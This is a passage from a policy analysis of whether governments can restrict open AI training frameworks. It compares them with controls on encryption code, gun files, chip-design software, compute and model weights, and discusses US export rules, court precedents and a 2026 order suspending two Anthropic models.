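Prosecutors also charged the developers for what they had done with the code. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. The following month, Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. US prosecutors have charged a third developer, Roman Semenov, who was still at large when Storm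 went on trial.

The charges against Storm concerned an alleged business, including the website that most people used to access the contracts and the profits its founders made. These charges offer little precedent for prosecuting an engineer who only posts a training framework.

### How a training framework differs

| | Encryption code | Gun files | Tornado Cash | Training framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
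| How narrowly can a rule define it? | Fairly narrowly, by function | Very narrowly, as a file ready to make a gun part | By listed address | Only broadly, or by a threshold that is hard to test |
| Lawful users | Almost everyone online | Hobbyists and gun makers | People who want financial privacy | Companies, universities and public laboratories |
| What else does a user need? | An ordinary computer | A printer and materials | Other users' deposits | Many chips, data and engineers |
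| Did copies stay available? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Already widely copied |
| US rule on publishing the code | Notice for non-standard methods | Licence for certain files | None | None |

The gun exception is workable partly because an expert can inspect a file and determine whether a machine could make a receiver from it. "Software that divides training among many chips" is a much less distinct category. PyTorch, a general machine-learning library, has functions that do this, and the communication libraries beneath it can be used for other kinds of computing. A rule could cover only frameworks that work on more than, say, 1,000 chips, but nobody could determine a framework's upper limit from its code. If the rule relied on demonstrated performance instead, developers could avoid it by testing their code only on small clusters before publishing it. They could also release the communication routines,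 kernels and checkpointing tools as separate projects.

Another obstacle to restricting open frameworks is that they have lawful users. Upstage, EleutherAI's volunteers and the Swiss team behind Apertus all trained models with them. Zeitouni (2022), in *Milling the F/LOSS*, notes that open-source licences forbid discrimination against particular people, groups or fields of work. If NVIDIA offered Megatron-LM only to approved nationalities, the software would no longer be open source in the usual sense, and NVIDIA would lose contributions from many outside engineers.

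One copy of a gun file is enough to make guns, and one copy of PGP was enough to keep messages secret. Megatron-LM, by contrast, does nothing dangerous without a cluster of chips, so the harm from publishing it is more remote and the government has another place to intervene. But one copy is still enough to defeat a restriction on the software, because a developer needs only one whether it has ten chips or 10,000.

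### How a court would probably test a licence requirement

If BIS required a licence before anyone posted a new version of a large-scale training framework, a court would first decide whether the First Amendment covered the code. Source code would qualify in the Sixth Circuit, but in the Third Circuit the developer would have to show how people use it to communicate. That should be easier for a framework than for a gun file, because engineers read one another's code, propose changes to it and learn from it how to arrange a training run. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues published their methods for Megatron-LM along with working code, much as Bernstein wanted to do with Snuffle. The government would answer that most users simply run the software. Its case would be stronger against a compiled package, which people cannot easily read.

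If the First Amendment applied, the court would probably use intermediate scrutiny, as long as the government was targeting what the code makes chips do and not the ideas it conveys. Officials would have to avoid describing the aim as slowing the spread of AI research. The Ninth Circuit panel warned that restricting encryption to hold back scientific ideas would strike at the "heartland" of the First Amendment. Its opinion is not binding, but other judges may find the reasoning persuasive.

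The government would then need evidence that the rule would work. It could argue that withholding updates would slow foreign developers that had bought new chips. Challengers would reply that Huawei already has MindSpore and a copy of Megatron-LM's code, and that AI agents have begun to write frameworks. They could add that the government already licenses chips, and that licensing chips burdens much less speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, a rule need not be the least restrictive one possible, but it must not restrict substantially more speech than its purpose requires.

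A court could strike down the rule on procedural grounds even if it accepted the evidence. A court that followed the withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion would ask for clear criteria, a short deadline and prompt judicial review. BIS could write the criteria and the deadline itself. However, Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary court review, so the agency might need legislation to guarantee developers prompt judicial review.

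A court might still uphold the rule. In 2001 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. It treated the code as speech but accepted a restriction aimed at what the program did, even though copies were on many other websites. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, as the Supreme Court did in January 2025 when it upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, expects courts to uphold export decisions generally.

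Cremean also argues that many controls on AI software would not work. Under the 2018 law behind the export regulations, officials must consider foreign development of an emerging technology, the effect of controls on American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread. All three considerations would weigh against a rule on open frameworks. Courts may have little power to enforce them directly, but the same facts would weaken the government's defence of the rule under intermediate scrutiny.

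A broad licence requirement for publishing source code would therefore probably fail in court, though this is uncertain because appeal courts disagree. A rule limited to compiled packages for very large clusters would have a better chance, but developers could publish the source code instead. A duty to notify BIS of new releases, modelled on the encryption rule, would be even easier to defend. Like China's automatic licences, it would give officials earlier warning of new methods, but it would not keep the code from anyone.

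Even a rule that eventually failed could restrict publication for years. Bernstein's lawsuit lasted eight years, and the dispute over New Jersey's gun files has lasted as long. NVIDIA depends on BIS for licences to sell its chips abroad, so it might stop publishing updates and leave a professor or a campaign group to bring the case. The *Bernstein* judges cited evidence of similar caution in the 1990s, when software vendors said that depending on export officials discouraged them from criticising the rules publicly.

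## Training software that can still be withheld

A government can no longer keep Megatron-LM from anyone, but a large training run also depends on software and expertise that can still be withheld. Some laboratories keep their training systems private, chip makers keep part of their software closed, and engineers can decline to help.

| What could be withheld | Who holds it | Means of refusal | A refused developer's main alternatives |
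|---|---|---|---|
| In-house training systems | The laboratories that wrote them | Secrecy, security | Open frameworks, hiring, theft |
| Drivers, firmware and libraries | Chip makers such as NVIDIA | Keeping back new versions, licence keys | Old versions, another maker's chips |
| Updates, support and direct help | Vendors and individual engineers | Closed support portals, rules on US persons | Modified copies, engineers from elsewhere |
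| Permission for a particular use | The copyright owner | Licence terms, lawsuits | Older versions, ignoring the terms |

### Laboratories' in-house systems

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep at least part of the software that trains their leading models private. They also publish little that would let outsiders judge how good it is. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size, the hardware, the amount of compute and the training method.

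DeepSeek disclosed enough about DeepSeek-V3, which it trained with its own framework, for anyone to work out the utilisation. The main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens and 37 billion active parameters, and took 2.664 million hours on NVIDIA H800 chips. By the usual rule of thumb, each chip therefore did

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion / (2.664 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion useful operations a second.

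That is about 35% of the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, but only 17% of its peak with the 8-bit numbers that DeepSeek used for most of the work. On the 16-bit measure, DeepSeek did slightly worse than Meta, which reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3 405B, and neither result is clearly beyond what an open framework could achieve. The best evidence of a larger gap comes from ByteDance, which found its private MegaScale about 1.34 times as efficient as the open Megatron-LM. At that ratio, a private framework would save about $250 million on the earlier example's billion-dollar run, and $2.2 million on the $8.8 million run.

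The gap also has a limit. If an open framework reaches 40% utilisation, a private one that does the same arithmetic at the same precision can be at most 2.5 times as efficient, because no chip can exceed its peak. A private framework that reached a more plausible 60% would be 1.5 times as efficient. A state-backed laboratory using the open framework could make up for that with 50% more chips, if it could get them.

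The limit does not apply to methods that reduce the arithmetic a model needs or let it use less precise numbers. A laboratory's private code contains many such methods, which a competent engineer could learn by reading it. The code may therefore be worth much more to a rival than its speed alone would make it, but outsiders cannot measure this.

Neither American export law nor China's draft controls add much protection, because laboratories already have strong commercial reasons to keep this code secret. Theft and staff departures are more serious risks. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese start-ups. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them in a training run. Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program, converted the notes to PDFs and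 uploaded them to a personal account. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Prosecutors did not need export law, and they began the case only after the files had left the company.

Code is hard to guard partly because it is small. At 40 characters a line, Megatron-LM's 149,000 lines come to about six megabytes, while Solar Open's weights take up 204 gigabytes. A limit on how much data can leave a company's network might stop someone from stealing the weights but would not stop them from taking the code. Many engineers also need to read and change a training framework every day. They take their know-how when they move to a competitor, and California, where many of the laboratories are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining competitors.

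A laboratory can earn money from a private framework without giving anyone a copy. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, introduced a service called Tinker in October 2025. Customers send data and instructions for adapting an open-weight model, and the company's software divides the work among its own chips. The company can close a customer's account at any time, so hosted access is much easier to withhold than downloaded code. But a refused customer could still rent chips and run an open framework.

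### Closed software from chip makers

Open frameworks depend on closed software whenever they run on NVIDIA chips. PyTorch, for instance, passes most matrix multiplications to cuBLAS, a closed library that comes with CUDA. Without CUDA, people could still read and change Megatron-LM's source code, but they could not use it to train models on NVIDIA chips.

CUDA runs on top of the driver and the firmware, a program on the chip that manages it. NVIDIA published the source code of part of its Linux driver in 2022 but kept the firmware closed. Its chips accept only firmware that carries NVIDIA's digital signature, so outsiders cannot replace it. This gives NVIDIA a great deal of control over each new generation of chips, which are useless until it supplies their software.

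NVIDIA would find it much harder to refuse one customer while supplying the rest. Anyone can download CUDA and the drivers, and a refused company could get copies from a supplier or a friend. NVIDIA would need to make the software check for a key. It already does this in a product that divides one chip among several virtual computers and slows down if it cannot find a valid licence. A similar check on all training would be an effective way to exclude a developer, but it would also give every foreign customer a reason to buy chips from another company. In practice, it would be a control on chips.

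CUDA's licence does not serve as a point of control for AI governance. It lets developers distribute certain files as part of their own programs, but not the whole package. It also forbids reverse-engineering the output of CUDA's tools to translate it for other companies' chips. That clause protects NVIDIA's sales but does not restrict who may train a model. A developer with its own source code can still adapt it to a rival's chip, and AMD offers free tools that convert much of the code automatically.

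The US government has not clearly used its stronger legal authority over CUDA. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip rule of November 2026 covers "associated software and technology" as well as the chips. But the control list's entries for such software mainly cover the design and production of advanced chips and computers, while CUDA runs finished ones. BIS could add an entry for software that operates advanced chips, but that would do the most harm to companies that already own them.

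CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. It includes a compiler, which turns programs into instructions for Ascend chips, as well as maths routines and a library for moving data between chips. Huawei said in September 2025 that it would publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year, and would open the compiler's interfaces but not the compiler itself. Chinese developers have trained large models on Ascend chips, so CANN works at scale, but it does not run on NVIDIA hardware. A company that lost access to CUDA would have to replace its chips and adapt its code to switch to CANN.

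That switch could bring legal trouble outside China. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed or produced several Ascend models in breach of US export rules, and that anyone who used or serviced them without permission risked penalties. A mid-sized company in Malaysia or the Gulf might therefore hesitate to buy Ascend chips even if CANN met its needs, while a Chinese state-backed laboratory has much less to fear from US penalties.

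### Updates, support and direct help

A company that already has the software may still need someone to fix it. Diagnosing Upstage's slow start-up took staff from five organisations. NVIDIA sells support contracts, and it could stop answering a customer's questions much faster than it could make its software stop working.

The US government can also restrict what people do, even when the software they work with is outside the export regulations. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a "US person" needs a licence to support certain foreign activities, such as building missiles or chemical weapons. The term covers American companies, citizens, green card holders and anyone in the United States. Support can include contract work or employment.

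In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended this licence requirement to US persons who support the development or production of certain chips in China. Soon afterwards, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. Much of what those engineers knew was not in any manual, so their customers could not download a substitute.

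Ordinary AI training is not on the list of restricted activities. Under BIS guidance from May 2025, a US person may need a licence to help train a model for a company headquartered in China only if they know the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The 2018 export law allows controls on US persons' services only for a short list of purposes, chiefly weapons of mass destruction and foreign military, security or intelligence services. To ban help with every large civilian training run, BIS would need a new law or a convincing argument that such runs serve one of those purposes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a law firm's summary, notes that BIS may also put foreign companies on the Entity List without an export violation.

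Such a ban would matter less to Huawei than to most companies. Huawei has more than 114,000 people in research and development, according to 中华网's *华为携手行芯推出“韬EDA” 推动国产芯片设计工具发展* (2026), a Chinese news report. A mid-sized company in a restricted country would have to hire engineers who were not US persons, or rely on publicly posted answers. The ban would hurt it most when a fault appeared only on its own cluster, because no public forum would have the records needed to diagnose the fault.

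Developers could also lose access to updates through code-hosting platforms. In July 2019, Microsoft's GitHub restricted private repositories and paid services for users in Iran, Syria and Crimea because of US sanctions. It left public repositories open to them, and restored full service in Iran in January 2021 after the US government granted it a licence. GitHub has sometimes gone further than the law required, for example by removing Tornado Cash's code. But Megatron-LM is in a public repository, and even if GitHub blocked a user, copies would remain on Chinese sites such as Gitee.

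Platforms and projects can exclude contributors more easily than they can exclude readers. In October 2024 the maintainers of Linux, the open-source operating system that most AI clusters use, removed about a dozen Russian developers from their official list, citing legal compliance. The developers could still download Linux and change their own copies, but they lost their say over what went into the official version. Russian companies may now have to maintain more changes themselves. The Entity List does not ban public collaboration, so Huawei's engineers can still contribute to open projects.

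### Licences that forbid certain uses

The owner of a framework could publish it with a licence that prohibits, say, military use or training runs above 10^26 operations. In 2022, BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOM, placed similar restrictions on the model's weights, forbidding uses that included some kinds of deception and surveillance, but it released its code under an ordinary open-source licence.

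A limit on uses, like a ban on particular nationalities, would mean that the software was no longer open source. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the accepted definition since 1998, gives bans on use in business and in genetic research as examples of limits it rules out. This is partly because a training run combines code from dozens of projects. If each had its own list of forbidden uses, a company's lawyers would have to check every list against everything the company might later do. Many companies would avoid projects with such restrictions.

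New licence terms also don't apply to copies already released. DeepSpeed's licence, Apache 2.0, grants its rights permanently to anyone who follows its conditions, so Microsoft could restrict only later versions. Users who disliked the restriction could keep developing the last open version. This happened with Terraform, a program for managing cloud servers. In August 2023, its owner, HashiCorp, barred competitors from using new versions. Within weeks, a group of companies had started a rival project from the older code, and the Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had adopted it.

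Licence terms can still influence a company that a court can reach. An American appeals court held in 2008 that a copyright owner can sue someone who breaks the conditions of an open-source licence. Upstage and Reflection would probably obey a restriction, because a lawsuit could drive away investors and customers.

A state-backed user has much less to lose. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from one of Meta's Llama models, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta called the use unauthorised but could do little about it. The researchers had named Llama in a published paper, but a breach of a framework's licence would be harder to discover, since a finished model rarely shows which framework its developer used.

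### The 2020 control on software for satellite images

The US Bureau of Industry and Security has put AI training software on its control list once. From 6 January 2020, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain programs to any country except Canada. These programs train a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. The only licence exception was for US government agencies.

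The definition was very narrow. A program needed a licence only if it did all four of the following:

- gave the user a graphical interface for marking examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house, in an image;
- evened out the differences in scale, colour and rotation between the examples;
- trained a network to detect the object from them;
- used the trained network to find the object by matching its rotational pattern.

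A company could avoid the rule by leaving out the graphical interface. The rule also exempted published programs, so it did not affect PyTorch or the many open tools for analysing images. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* (2020) that controls on this software were new to the export regulations, and suggested that machine-learning experts comment on whether the software was available abroad.

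The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a temporary category whose entries last one year. It can renew an entry twice if the government has proposed the same control to an international body, in this case the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (BIS, 2022) explains why BIS needed both renewals. The arrangement did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its members had too little time for the proposal in 2021. Any further extension required a senior official to determine that it was in the national interest.

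CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, a June 2026 copy of the official table, shows no extension past 6 January 2023. The table, last amended in January 2022, lists that date as the day the software would become EAR99 unless BIS reclassified it or renewed the entry. The control therefore seems to have lapsed after three years without other countries adopting it.

BIS could control private training frameworks the way it controlled geospatial software in 2020, through a rule that took effect on the day of publication without prior public comment. But developers could easily design around an entry as precise as the geospatial one, while a broad entry would apply to software that laboratories rarely export. If other countries did not adopt the same control, a British or Japanese company could still sell a similar framework to the customers that American companies had to refuse.

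### The 2025 halt in chip-design software

Engineers design modern chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which arranges billions of transistors and checks that the design will work. The American companies Synopsys and Cadence and the German-owned Siemens EDA dominate the market. The Taipei Times (2025), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported that together they held more than 70% of the Chinese market in spring 2025.

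According to a filing by Cadence (2025), BIS told the company on 23 May 2025 that it needed a licence to supply EDA software if any party to the transaction was in China, or was a Chinese military user in any country. BIS did not publish a rule. The law firm Kirkland's briefing *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes letters to the three companies. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day.

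Synopsys then stopped sales and new orders in China and closed its support portal to Chinese customers. The Taipei Times reported that the measures also applied to employees of international companies at sites in China. On 2 July BIS withdrew the restrictions with immediate effect, ending a licence requirement that had lasted 40 days for Cadence. Synopsys began restoring access (Synopsys, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) links the decision to an agreement in which both countries eased restrictions on important technologies.

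BIS could act so quickly because EDA software was closed and came from few suppliers. The programs commonly need a licence key that expires, and customers pay for regular updates and expert help. A similar letter to NVIDIA about CUDA might partly work, although customers could keep using their existing copies.

Forty days is too short to show how much the loss of EDA software would delay China's chip designers. Huawei's case covers a longer period. It lost access to American technology in 2019 and began working on replacements that year with Phlexing, an EDA company in Hangzhou. In November 2026 the two companies presented a chain of Chinese design tools that they had tried on a real chip project. 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026) describes the two main programs. GloryEX calculates the electrical resistance and capacitance of a chip's wiring, and GloryBolt checks that the chip's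 power supply is stable. The companies added 27 functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan another 30 in 2027.

Those programs cover only part of the design process. *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools* (Li, 2026) reports that Empyrean, another Chinese EDA company, is buying businesses to fill gaps in verification, logic optimisation and the placement and wiring of components. Analysts quoted in *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?* (Cao, 2026) thought it would be far from easy to break American dominance. Seven years of restrictions have therefore forced Huawei to do a great deal of engineering work, but they did not stop it from designing chips, and it released a new phone processor in 2023. Limits on chip manufacturing also held Huawei back over the same period, so its progress does not show how much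 the software restrictions alone slowed it.

Some restricted customers also obtained American tools by deception. Cadence supplied China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021, while the university was on the Entity List. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* describes sales through an alias, the Central South CAD Center. Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred the technology, and the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a $95 million penalty. A supplier of closed software at least has customer records that investigators can examine, unlike the publisher of an open framework.

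The suppliers still want Chinese customers. IT之家 (2026) reported that in October 2026 Synopsys was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it build design tools for the local market, similar to those it is developing with OpenAI. If a ban lasted long, such companies would lose one of their fastest-growing markets, and customers there would switch to Huawei's partners and Empyrean.

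## Compute, model weights and data as alternative points of control

A government that cannot withhold open training frameworks can still act on chips, on the weights of finished models or on training data, and some of these are much easier to control.

The table scores each input on the four properties that Sastry and colleagues identified in compute. Two more columns cover whether a government can take the input away from people who already have it, and which developers would have to stop training without it. The scores are rough judgements. The table scores published and unpublished forms separately because a government has far less power over the published ones.

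| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply | Can a government withdraw it later? | Developers it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published training frameworks | Low | Low | Low | Low | No, apart from updates | Hardly any |
| Private training software | Low | Medium | Low | High | Not from anyone who holds a copy | Hardly any while open frameworks exist |
| Compute | High | High | High | High | Rented chips yes, sold chips no | Those without another source of chips, mainly at 10^25 operations and above |
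| Closed model weights | Low | Medium | High | High | Not from anyone who holds a copy | None that train their own models |
| Hosted access to a closed model | High | High | High | High | Yes, within hours | None directly |
| Open model weights | Low | Low | High | Medium | No | Groups that only adapt models, and only if developers stop publishing |
| Public text collections | Low | Low | Medium | Low | No | None |
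| Commissioned training data | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Future orders only | Probably none, though their models might be worse |

Software scores badly because outsiders cannot see who runs Megatron-LM, measure how much training it makes possible or take it back.

### Compute

Officials can set numerical limits on chips, and one abandoned US rule did so in great detail. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Buyers from 18 allied countries could mostly have used an exemption. China and other countries under US arms embargoes would have stayed under the existing, stricter rules.

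Every other country would have had a limit of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that passed a security review could have installed more. Their limit in each country would have risen from 633 million units in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS chose these figures to keep such companies about 12 months behind the clusters that the most advanced models would need. A government could not write a similar schedule for training frameworks, because nobody can say how many months of progress a given piece of code is worth.

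The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. It has since adopted narrower rules, some stricter and some looser. In January 2026 it relaxed the limits on sales to China. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for chips such as NVIDIA's H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 but has more and faster memory. It now considers applications for chips up to roughly that level case by case, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The exporter has to certify that American customers will not wait longer as a result, and an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence when a Chinese company wants the chips for a site in a third country.

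In November the administration tightened the rules on renting advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) provides for case-by-case decisions on licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies, so it is not a complete ban. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which exporters need a licence, because it saw a high risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Buyers in those five countries with an American parent company are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the sale.

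The threshold for data centres, about 760 H100s, would affect some developers much more than others. At 40% utilisation, that many chips perform

760 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^17 useful operations a second.

A Chinese company with that much rented capacity could train a model of Solar Open's size in about 55 days. A run of 10^25 operations would take more than a year, and one of 10^26 more than ten years. The rule therefore still allows a mid-sized company to train models but seriously hinders a leading laboratory. Newer chips have higher ratings, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold, but their combined computing power is about the same.

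BIS also anticipated that operators might spread customers over several sites. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share resources and balance work between them count as one. Even so, software for training a single model across distant sites may weaken this control.

Another weakness of the rule is its exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. ByteDance needs large numbers of chips for that purpose, and the same chips can train language models. An operator can count the chips a customer rents much more easily than it can find out what the customer does with them.

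A government can cut off access to rented chips that customers are already using. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence, and BIS threatens future export restrictions on those that continue without one. The rule also applies to operators that start serving such customers long after buying the chips. But owners of chips already in China can use them until the chips fail or become too slow to be worth running.

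The number of chips smuggled into China may be very large. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news site's summary of work by the research firm of that name, reports that restricted NVIDIA chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have arrived there. Sastry and colleagues put 20,000 H100s at 25 megawatts, which implies about 1.2 million H100s, or fewer if the 1.5 gigawatts includes cooling. The estimate is second-hand and the summary does not explain the method, but even a fraction of that many chips would be a large leak. Smugglers still have to move every chip, whereas one copy of a framework is enough for any number of users. Compute therefore keeps its high score for excludability, though the score describes what a government could do with good enforcement.

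SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled in roughly the two weeks after the November rule. That figure measures lost sales and doesn't show how much later Chinese laboratories will finish their models. Some laboratories may train at home instead and use foreign data centres to run the finished models.

#### What shortages have cost Chinese developers

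The evidence here is mostly indirect. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek wrote in its late 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that the company had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to NVIDIA's for training.

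This evidence does not show how long the delay was. A company that trails its competitors may prefer to blame a shortage of chips, and the attempt that failed on Huawei's hardware could have been partly a software problem. The evidence does show that a leading Chinese laboratory, with good engineers and its own training framework, regarded chips as the constraint, and no laboratory of that standing has made a similar complaint about frameworks.

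The strongest evidence against the effectiveness of chip controls is Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, writes that it came close to the leading American models. Nearly four years of chip controls had not kept Chinese developers far behind. That could mean that the controls matter little, that developers got around them, or that the gap would have closed sooner without them. The reported number of smuggled and rented chips makes it plausible that developers got around the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

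Chinese-made chips also limit what controls on compute can achieve. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each with a peak speed of about 780 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for another model, that cluster could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 60 days and one of 10^26 in about 20 months. A state-backed laboratory can therefore reach 10^25 operations without any American chips. To reach 10^26 in a reasonable time, it would need several times as many Ascends, and Huawei faces restrictions on manufacturing them.

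### The 2025 control on model weights

The 2025 framework also contained the first US export control on model weights. BIS explained that it focused on weights and chips rather than training code because model designs and their supporting code are often public, and a competitor may be able to reverse-engineer those that aren't more easily than it could train new weights. A country that obtained the code would still need either the finished weights or thousands of advanced chips to train its own.

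The argument works well for published frameworks but is weaker for a laboratory's private methods. BIS partly conceded this in the same document when it attributed the lead of closed models in part to "proprietary algorithmic advances" that produced more capable models with the same compute. Those advances are in the laboratories' private code. BIS seems to have judged that laboratories would guard them anyway, or that it could not define them well enough to write a rule.

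Weights are easier to define. The BIS control applied to closed models, those with unpublished weights, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. Developers budget operations before a training run, so they know in advance whether a model will reach that threshold. BIS accepted that the number of operations only approximates what a model can do, and the approximation becomes less accurate as training methods improve.

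The control did not cover published weights, because BIS thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Researchers used open models to study safety, and small companies adapted them for purposes such as translation. BIS knew of no open-weight model that had taken 10^26 operations to train.

That exemption created a difficulty. If anyone could download an open model, there was little point in restricting a closed model that was no better. BIS dealt with it by letting the threshold rise. Let F be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the best open-weight model. A closed model came under the control only if its training had used at least

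max(10^26, F) operations.

Someone who started from published weights and trained them further stayed outside the control as long as the extra training used no more than

max(2 × 10^25, F/4) operations.

Suppose the best open model were as capable as one that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that would then need no licence. A company could also use up to 5 × 10^25 operations to improve an open model, about 35 times as many as Upstage planned for the whole of Solar Open.

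The rising threshold kept the control from restricting what people could already download, but it also let any developer in the world narrow the control by publishing a strong model. Had the rule still been in force in July 2026, the release of Kimi K3 could have exempted every American model that was no better, leaving only a small group of more capable models under the control.

By default, BIS would refuse licenses to send the weights of models above the threshold to most destinations, since a single leak could give a hostile group permanent possession of the model. Companies from the United States and the 18 allied countries could move weights among most of their own sites if they met security conditions. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on chips made with American technology. The US government could therefore use its control over chips to claim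 legal authority over what people produced with them. It can't do the same with Megatron-LM, because the regulations don't cover the code.

Companies never had to comply with the framework. The administration announced its end shortly before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officials never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that its removal also ended the separate classification for model weights. The control therefore shows in detail how such a rule could be designed, but not how well it would have kept weights from anyone.

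Closed weights get only a medium score for excludability because the laboratory that holds them can refuse to share them but may fail to prevent theft. They are easier to guard than code, but a stolen copy is as hard to recover as a published framework.

### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government restricted two closed models in 2026 by a quite different route, an order to their developer. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

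Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. It left its other models running.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said the method had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws in the demonstration it reviewed, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The government published no comparable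 account, so there is little to check Anthropic's version against.

The Commerce Department eased the restrictions in stages. A letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations without a licence (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included about 100 organisations (Moon, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers worldwide had access again by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

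What Anthropic did in return is mostly unknown. The letter of 26 June mentions a commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the company had changed, particularly to keep foreign nationals out. In the same period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a few approved customers, after a request from the government.

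No other input in the table has disappeared so fast. One letter to one company cut off users worldwide on the day it arrived, which no government could do with a framework, a public dataset or a chip in someone else's building. Although the order required a licence only for foreigners, it also cut off Americans, because Anthropic had no way to tell the two groups apart. If providers start checking nationality or admitting customers by name, as with the list of 100 organisations, a later order could be more selective.

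The legal basis was less secure than the practical one. Customers of a hosted model never possess the software or the weights. BIS stated that its 2025 control on weights placed no new restrictions on hosted use, and it exempted foreign employees of American companies from the licence requirement. The June order took the opposite position on both points and ended before a court could rule on it.

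The order also did not stop anyone from training a model, and its effect on other developers was indirect. A foreign team that relied on Fable 5 to write training software would have had to switch to another model for 18 days. Anthropic's older models, its American competitors' models and Chinese open-weight models all remained available. A longer order that covered every leading American provider would slow such a team more, and it might delay a replacement training framework more than any restriction on the existing one would.

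### Why users of open weights can skip most of the training

Khawam points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Anyone who adapts a published model also skips the part of the work where training frameworks matter most.

Suppose a small company wants to adapt Solar Open to its own documents and has a billion tokens of text. By the usual rule of thumb, the work takes at most

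6 × 12 billion × 1 billion = 7.2 × 10^19 operations.

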